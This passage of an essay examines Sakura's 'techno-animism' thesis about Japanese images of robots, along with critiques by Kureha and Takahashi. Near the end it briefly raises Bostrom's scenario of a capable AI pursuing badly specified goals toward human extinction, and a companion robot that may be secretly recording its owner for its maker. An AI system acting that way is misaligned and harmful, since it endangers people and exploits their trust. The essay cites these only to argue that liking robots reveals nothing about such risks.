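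This is the weakest step in the argument. A member of the seken has to worry about what the others think, and nothing in a picture of a robot looking at a camera suggests that the robot is under that pressure. Sakura counted pictures in which both figures look at the viewer, so some of his cases may just show a person and a machine posing for a photograph. He also recorded only the direction of gaze, not what the pair were looking at, although the kind of object was central to Kitayama's account of the shared emotion.

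Sakura also cites the films of Yasujirō Ozu, in which adults often look in the same direction instead of at each other. In *Tokyo Story* (1953), an elderly couple sit side by side looking out to sea. The critic Shigehiko Hasumi objected to calling Ozu's films "Japanese", because his techniques are not confined to one culture. Sakura accepts this point about Ozu's film grammar, but argues that the films still truthfully portray family relationships in the 1950s, including their paternalism and misogyny. This doesn't fully answer Hasumi's objection, because Sakura's evidence is where the characters look, which is a matter of film grammar.

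He then adds an argument from art history about the relation between a picture and its viewer. Tanaka argues that when perspective drawing reached Japan from Europe in about the eighteenth century, artists used it to connect the world in the picture with the viewer's world, not to make scenes more realistic. She builds on work by the art historian Fumikazu Kishi on theatre prints by Masanobu Okumura. In these prints, the lines of the auditorium converge, as in European perspective, and convey the excitement of a large audience, while lines that stay parallel present the actors and their expressions. Kishi considers this mixture deliberate, though many people had attributed it to a poor grasp of the European technique.

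Another art historian, Shūji Takashina, contrasts the fixed viewpoint of Western painting with a moving Japanese one, and sees the frame in Japanese art as a loose boundary. Sakura illustrates this with Utagawa Hiroshige's print of the Haneda ferry, which shows only parts of the boatman's limbs, with the rest of him outside the frame. The viewer seems to be sitting in the boat. Sakura infers that a person and a robot shown side by side are inviting the viewer to join them, which puts the robot on roughly the same level as the person and the viewer.

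Sakura says that he lacks professional skills in this field and that experts need to examine the argument. He also did not measure perspective or framing in the robot pictures, and cameras produce converging lines in any country. Western painters could draw the viewer in too, as Diego Velázquez did in *Las Meninas* (1656) by painting himself looking straight at whoever stands in front of the canvas. The art history enriches Sakura's interpretation but adds no evidence about robots.

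Sakura concludes that Japanese pictures treat robots as comrades or "fellows" of about the same rank as people. He thinks this may be one reason why predictions that AI will dominate humanity have resonated less in Japan, though he allows that Western fear of robots may have shaped Western pictures rather than the reverse. His view of the face-to-face pictures is less settled. In one passage he suggests that they show robots as subordinate, "rather like pet animals", but in his abstract he writes that Western society has no code that fixes whether robots are superior or inferior to humans, which makes it easy to see them as a threat. Two of the 50 Japanese pictures of robots without people also included a pet animal, and there he takes the closeness to animals as a sign of fellowship. The face-to-face pose need not imply unequal rank, since two people who talk as equals usually face each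 other.

The Japanese pictures can also be read without assuming equal rank. In a slide for a RIKEN symposium, Sakura (2022) wrote that the same study raised the possibility that people in Japan see robots as similar to small children. This reading fits the comparison with mother-and-child prints better, but it makes the robot a dependant rather than an equal. It also fits Michio Okada's "weak robots", which Sakura mentions with approval. Okada's group builds machines with deliberate shortcomings, such as a "sociable trash box" that depends on children, and has found that such robots make communication easier. Sakura suggests that the idea may come from a Japanese view of robots as friends, but people can be fond of something that needs their help without thinking it their equal.

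### Robots and apes

Sakura began in primatology and sees a parallel there. In photographs, he writes, Japanese primatologists are often looking in the same direction as the gorillas and chimpanzees they study, while European and American researchers more often face the animals. Apes and robots are both humanlike without being human, so a culture might treat the two in similar ways. The Japanese habit of treating apes as humanlike helped primatologists discover complex societies and the beginnings of culture among the animals, though critics have often called it unscientific. Sakura suggests that Japanese people may also view robots as humanlike.

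Sakura's evidence for this idea is unpublished preliminary data, and he gives no numbers. Photographs of researchers who follow wild apes through a forest will differ from photographs of those who test apes in a laboratory, so a fair comparison would have to match the kind of work. A questionnaire he ran in Japan also counts somewhat against the parallel. In the grant report, Sakura says that many respondents saw robots as being like living things, but many said no when he asked whether they felt the same way about robots and animals. He infers that people may feel something animistic towards both, but that the feeling differs in kind. He was still analysing the answers when he wrote the report.

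### East, West and East Asia

Sakura relies on the familiar contrast between Judeo-Christian and East Asian ideas of nature to explain why the two cultures might see apes and robots differently. He calls it "generally accepted" that East Asian thought stresses the unity of people and nature, but not everyone accepts this. Kureha cites historical work by Ikuo Nakamura, who argues that Japanese people traditionally felt something closer to awe and fear than to gentleness towards animals, as in memorial services for whales. Sakura sets aside the stereotype that Japanese people love robots, but he risks replacing it with an older one about East and West.

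He is aware of the risk, and one task he sets for later research is a more careful study of Western thought, which has its own traditions of joining the subject to its surroundings. He names the philosophers Henri Bergson and Maurice Merleau-Ponty and the biologist Jakob von Uexküll as examples. If such ideas run deep in Europe, a difference in philosophies of nature cannot easily explain the difference in photographs, though that difference could still be real and have a more ordinary cause.

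The study's design adds to the problem, because comparing two languages can only produce a contrast between two cultures. In an interview published by the Japanese-German Center Berlin (JDZB), a researcher remarked how difficult it is to work out who uses which images of AI for what purpose "without constructing cultural differences oneself". Even if Sakura's counts are right, they do not show which side is unusual. If French, German, Korean and Chinese searches all returned pictures like the Japanese ones, the English habit would be the one that needs explaining.

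Sakura wants to compare Japan, Korea, Taiwan and China, which he expects to have much in common because of their forested environments and their roots in ancient Chinese culture. He writes in the grant report that strict pandemic entry rules kept him out of Taiwan and South Korea until October and November 2022, and that he managed only brief preliminary interviews there. He describes no new count of pictures, although he could have repeated the image searches in Korean and Chinese without travelling.

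## Is techno-animism a useful idea or a national stereotype?

In a talk at a Science Council of Japan forum on the sense of security on 5 November 2022, Sakura put forward the hypothesis that if some people do regard robots as fellows, that attitude might make it easier to live with intelligent machines. He also warned that the concept of techno-animism has serious faults.

### The case for easing fear

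Isaac Asimov called the fear of artificial beings the Frankenstein complex. Sakura extends the term to the unease that people feel, alongside admiration, about any new technology. The public uses the word "AI" loosely, and few specialists call themselves AI experts, since their fields are machine learning or language processing. Software has no colour, shape or smell, so people need something concrete to attach the idea to, and Sakura thinks this is usually a robot. On this view, efforts to make people feel secure with AI should focus mainly on how they relate to robots that contain it.

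Sakura then drew on research showing that people judge risk mainly by how new something is and how dreadful it seems. The dread that a robot inspires varies with its looks and functions, but he presumed that its novelty is always high. A robot with AI would then seem risky just by existing. He suggested that techno-animism, in his broad sense of reading elements of life into machines, could reduce this perceived risk and the groundless unease that comes with it.

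His abstract does not explain how this would work. Perhaps a machine that seems alive feels less new because people group it with familiar things like people and pets. But living things can be frightening too, and a machine that seems to have a will of its own might frighten people more than a plain tool would. An experiment could measure how risky people think a robot is before and after they come to see it as lifelike, but Sakura cites none. His assumption about robots is also dated. He spoke less than four weeks before the release of ChatGPT, which has no body and is known to people as text on a screen.

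Sakura himself criticised techno-animism as theoretically vague and easily attached to Japanese ultranationalist thinking, which exalts a supposed national essence. People who say that the Japanese see life in machines can easily go on to say that only Japan knows how to live with them. He wanted to improve the concept so that it no longer lent itself to such thinking.

Two years earlier, in an Asahi Lecture at the University of Tokyo on 23 December 2020, Sakura had explained unease about technology without invoking animism. He gave examples of past alarm. People feared that a photograph would take their soul, and critics thought that stereos spoiled concentrated listening. Others complained that pencils with erasers made children careless, and according to his slides, nineteenth-century Britain banned such pencils. He compared our attachment to familiar technology to ducklings imprinting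 on the first thing they see. He also quoted the novelist Douglas Adams, who joked that whatever exists when you are born is normal, whatever appears before you turn 30 is exciting, and whatever comes later is the beginning of the end of civilisation, until it has been around for about ten years.

The handout gives a further cause. Copernicus, Darwin and Freud each pushed humans away from the centre of things, and Sakura asked whether science is unkind to people by nature. Scientists test hypotheses slowly and review one another's work, whereas in everyday life people rely on intuition and jump to conclusions. He proposed connecting scientific and everyday knowledge through an *engawa*, the veranda of a Japanese house, which is neither quite inside nor quite outside. He credited Japan with a particular strength in the technology of daily life, from packed lunches to architecture, but did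 not invoke spirits or souls.

The 2020 lecture makes the 2022 proposal look less necessary, because if Adams is roughly right, the novelty of robots will wear off by itself, whatever people believe about life in machines.

### What the research project found

Both talks took place during the research project on techno-animism that Sakura led from April 2019 to March 2023, with the anthropologist Akinori Kubo and Tatsuhiro Kamisato of Chiba University. At the outset, Sakura argued that Western cultural frameworks dominate discussion of AI ethics and that the discussion also needs views drawn from East Asian societies. He chose techno-animism as the central concept and planned to examine its defects as well as its uses.

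In the final report, dated May 2023, Sakura warns against a kind of Orientalism in which writers borrow "Eastern" thought superficially to criticise the modern West and lose sight of the problems that AI and robots cause. He complains that existing accounts neglect what anthropologists have learned about animism, and that nobody had properly worked out whether an idea meant to explain pop culture could apply to real engineering.

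Sakura compared Anne Allison's account with those of Tadao Umesao and Takuji Okuno, all of whom held that an animistic outlook survives in industrial Japan. He thought they had some grounds for this, and pointed to *tsukumogami*, the tools of Japanese folklore that acquire a spirit with age. But he wanted a theory that included newer work, such as that of the French anthropologist Philippe Descola. Descola distinguishes four ways of classifying beings, according to whether they resemble humans in body and in inner life. In animism, other beings have a humanlike inner life but a different kind of body. Descola developed the scheme from fieldwork in the Amazon, so it doesn't support the idea that animism is particularly Japanese.

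On short visits to Taiwan and South Korea, Sakura found mixed hints about techno-animism. In Taiwan he saw Buddhist figures being turned into cute mascots, which he thought might be related to it, but an exhibition at the Confucius temple in Taipei stressed mathematical rationality. In South Korea he wondered whether the animal mascots of the messaging app KakaoTalk were also related, but a professor of design told him that Korean characters and industrial products drew almost nothing from an animist tradition.

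He concluded that Japanese robotics contains some examples of techno-animism, that whether the trait is uniquely Japanese needs more study, and that the concept is useful to a certain extent. The evidence for its usefulness is thin. The English summary says techno-animism "proves effective" in fostering a society of humans and machines, but the Japanese summary presents this effectiveness as the project's starting point. The research included interviews with experts, a rereading of earlier theorists and a public survey about animals, machines and stones, but the report describes no test of whether seeing life in machines makes people less afraid of them.

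Sakura hoped that further research would free techno-animism from a narrow nationalism that considers only Japan, but his most recent work returns to Japan. Sakura (2026) reports in a RIKEN poster, *Science, Technology and Society Team*, that his group has placed techno-animism within the history of Japanese animist thought, as a basis for clarifying what Japanese ideas can contribute to thinking about AI and civilisation. A good history could show how recent some supposedly ancient beliefs are, but it could also help nationalists claim that techno-animism has a long Japanese past.

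### Kureha's critique

In a 2021 paper against the popular view, Makoto Kureha deals mostly with older writers such as Umesao and does not discuss Sakura. Umesao told an international design conference in Kyoto in 1973 that the gods had begun to live in buildings, machines and tools. His evidence was that people put New Year decorations on their cars and offered rice cakes to their telephones and televisions. Okuno, who was using the term "techno-animism" by 1983, held that East Asians had once talked with animals and plants and that the young now had the same friendly relations with cars, phones and robots.

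Kureha compares this with "eco-nationalism", the philosopher Masahiro Morioka's name for the belief that a nation can solve environmental problems by spreading its own traditions and values around the world. Both depend on the story that Japanese people have always lived in harmony with nature while Westerners tried to rule it. Historians have found strong evidence against that story. Katsutaka Hōjō argues that people in Japan have altered the forests since prehistoric times, and that treeless landscapes were widespread until the modern era. The image of a green, wooded countryside took hold only after the Second World War, when cedar plantations and rural depopulation made people forget the bare hills. Conrad Totman found that logging twice caused a forest crisis in Japan before industrialisation. In the early modern crisis, the shogunate and the villages saved the forests by restricting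 felling and planting trees, for practical reasons rather than out of love of nature. Morioka adds that European and American thinkers have been calling for coexistence with nature for 200 years.

This history weakens the claim about friendliness more than the claim about animism. Kureha himself points out that stories of tsukumogami go back at least to the Muromachi period (1336–1573), so the idea that an artefact can have a spirit is not modern. But he doubts that religion is enough to explain the survey results on souls in objects. The tools in the stories also sometimes curse people, which makes the tradition an odd remedy for the fear of machines. This is a difficulty for Sakura's proposal too.

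Kureha also finds the promised benefits unclear. Okuno connected the gap between humans and machines with war, terrorism, environmental destruction and the excessive pursuit of efficiency, and hoped that techno-animism would close it. Kureha replies that these problems are too different to share one cause, and that becoming attached to weapons would hardly prevent a war. Seeing life in robots might not prevent vandalism either, such as the 2015 attack in Philadelphia in which someone tore the head and arms off hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot. The research on children showed that people can mistreat a robot even when they see it as humanlike. Kureha grants that techno-animism might make it easier to introduce robots, which would help a country short of workers, but nobody knows how much easier.

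Kureha is more worried about the harm that praise for a national trait can do, drawing on Jennifer Robertson's 2017 book about Japanese robotics. She found that engineers who gave robots a gender tended to reproduce stereotypes about men's and women's work without noticing the danger. When she raised women's employment, some cut her off by calling it a Western way of thinking. She also describes how the city of Nanto gave Paro, a robot seal, an entry in the family register in 2011, with its Japanese developer as the father. Foreigners who have lived in Japan for decades cannot have such an entry unless they naturalise. These cases show how people can use the contrast between Japan and the West to avoid criticism, but not that seeing life in machines caused the stereotypes or the exclusion.

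The other danger is to users. In a talk in December 2022, Kureha listed three concerns from the literature on robot ethics. A robot that appears to have feelings may deceive people. They may come to depend on it and neglect one another. And a manufacturer may exploit their attachment, for instance by inventing needs for the robot that cost the owner money. But he points out that most people who talk to a robot as if it had a mind will say it has none when asked directly, so they may just be playing along, though children and people with dementia could be misled. He knows of no good evidence of serious psychological harm. He thinks the habit of treating robots like animals is usually harmless, but sees no reason to praise it.

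Kureha warns that roboticists who have promoted an unfounded story about the national character will be badly placed to demand evidence from their critics. Japan has had popular scares about "game brain" and "smartphone brain", and he expects that "robot brain" may follow.

Kureha gave this talk at an online symposium on 10 December 2022. According to Sakura's final report, his project held an online symposium on techno-animism that day, with anthropologists, philosophers and roboticists. The titles differ slightly, but it was almost certainly the same event. The speakers are not named in the report, so the talk is not evidence that Kureha and Sakura debated each other. It does suggest that Sakura's project hosted one of the sharpest critics of techno-animism.

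Sakura and Kureha both doubt that Japanese people are specially fond of robots, and both think that writers have used "techno-animism" too loosely. In a March 2021 talk, an earlier version of his argument, Kureha warned against easy nationalism, much as Sakura did the following year. But Sakura wants to repair the concept, while Kureha wants roboticists to stop promoting it and collect evidence instead. Much of the critique doesn't apply to Sakura's broad definition, which requires neither religion nor Japanese superiority. The doubts about benefits and the worry about users still apply, since a company can exploit someone's attachment to a robot in any country.

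### Takahashi's reply

Yuko Takahashi, who had surveyed students' beliefs about souls in things, shares Kureha's suspicion of people who celebrate techno-animism but rejects his remedy. In a 2023 paper she divided animism into three kinds, according to how far people separate the living from the lifeless and reality from fantasy. She hoped this would give researchers from different fields a common vocabulary. Kureha answered the same year that she had misread and distorted his argument, and defended a robot ethics based on evidence. Takahashi (2025) replied in *「人と人以外との倫理」をめぐって* ("On 'ethics between humans and non-humans'") that Kureha often confuses what is the case with what ought to be.

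Takahashi's argument follows David Hume's observation that writers on morals slide from "is" to "ought" without explaining how. She thinks that animism exists in Japan and helps to explain how Japanese people see artefacts, and surveys can help to establish these facts. But whether animism should guide the treatment of robots is a question of value, which she thinks scientific evidence cannot settle. She criticises the enthusiasts for treating the fact of animism as an ideal, and Kureha for expecting evidence to lead to a good society of humans and robots.

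Takahashi also denies that animism can be the basis of an ethics. She argues that if a person, a dog, a robot, a dandelion and Mars are all the same kind of being, nothing follows about who should protect whom. She contrasts this with the Christian idea of stewardship, which gives humans a higher rank and therefore a responsibility. Her argument seems too quick, because someone who believes that a river has a spirit may well feel obliged not to pollute it. She does leave room for animism to contribute to an ethics if contact with other ways of thinking changes it.

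Her objection to Kureha is only partly fair. He explicitly sets aside whether techno-animism fits the facts before asking whether accepting it would be desirable, and she acknowledges that he separates the two questions there. Evidence also matters to questions of value when someone recommends something for its effects. If Okuno recommends techno-animism because it will improve relations between people and machines, he would lose that reason if a study showed it had no such effect. But evidence cannot show that people ought to accept robots more readily. Sakura assumes that they should, since he calls building coexistence with AI and robots an urgent task in his final report.

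### Warnings of superintelligence and extinction

The assumption matters most for the most serious possible dangers. Sakura remarks in *Robot and ukiyo-e* that two warnings about AI seem to have resonated less in Japan, perhaps partly because people there see robots differently. One is the singularity, a prediction he takes from Ray Kurzweil that AI will surpass human abilities around the middle of this century and eventually dominate humanity. The other is the argument that AI could cause human extinction, for which he cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

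Sakura gives no survey or other data to support the remark, and since he made it in 2021, it cannot be evidence of what Japanese people thought in 2025 or 2026. To test it, researchers would have to ask people in Japan and elsewhere the same questions about extinction, and ask separately how they regard robots. A difference in the answers about extinction might have nothing to do with robots, because Japanese readers may have come across the arguments less often, or heard them from fewer prominent people, rather than rejected them. Sakura also did not treat Japan as immune to the Frankenstein complex. In the 2020 lecture he illustrated it with Mary Shelley's novel and a Japanese survey that asked whether AI was a hope or a threat.

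Sakura proposed techno-animism only as a remedy for groundless fear, but he doesn't explain how to tell which fears are groundless. Novelty and dread help explain why something feels risky, but dangerous things can be new and dreaded too. Thalidomide and leaded petrol, for example, were once new. Sakura's historical examples make this problem easy to miss, because cameras, stereos and erasers all turned out to be fairly harmless.

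Bostrom's argument concerns what a very capable system might do in pursuit of goals that its makers had specified badly. It applies even if machines don't seem strange or hostile. Such a system could be as likeable as Astro Boy, and people who saw it as a fellow would learn nothing about its goals from doing so. If people in Japan did worry less about extinction because robots seemed friendly to them, they would be calmer without knowing any more about the danger.

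The same is true of more ordinary fears. Suppose an elderly woman distrusts the companion robot her family has bought. If she is afraid it will attack her in the night, giving it a name and getting used to it might help. But if she suspects it is recording her conversations for the manufacturer, somebody should find out whether it is, rather than encourage her to think of the robot as alive, which would only make her easier to exploit.
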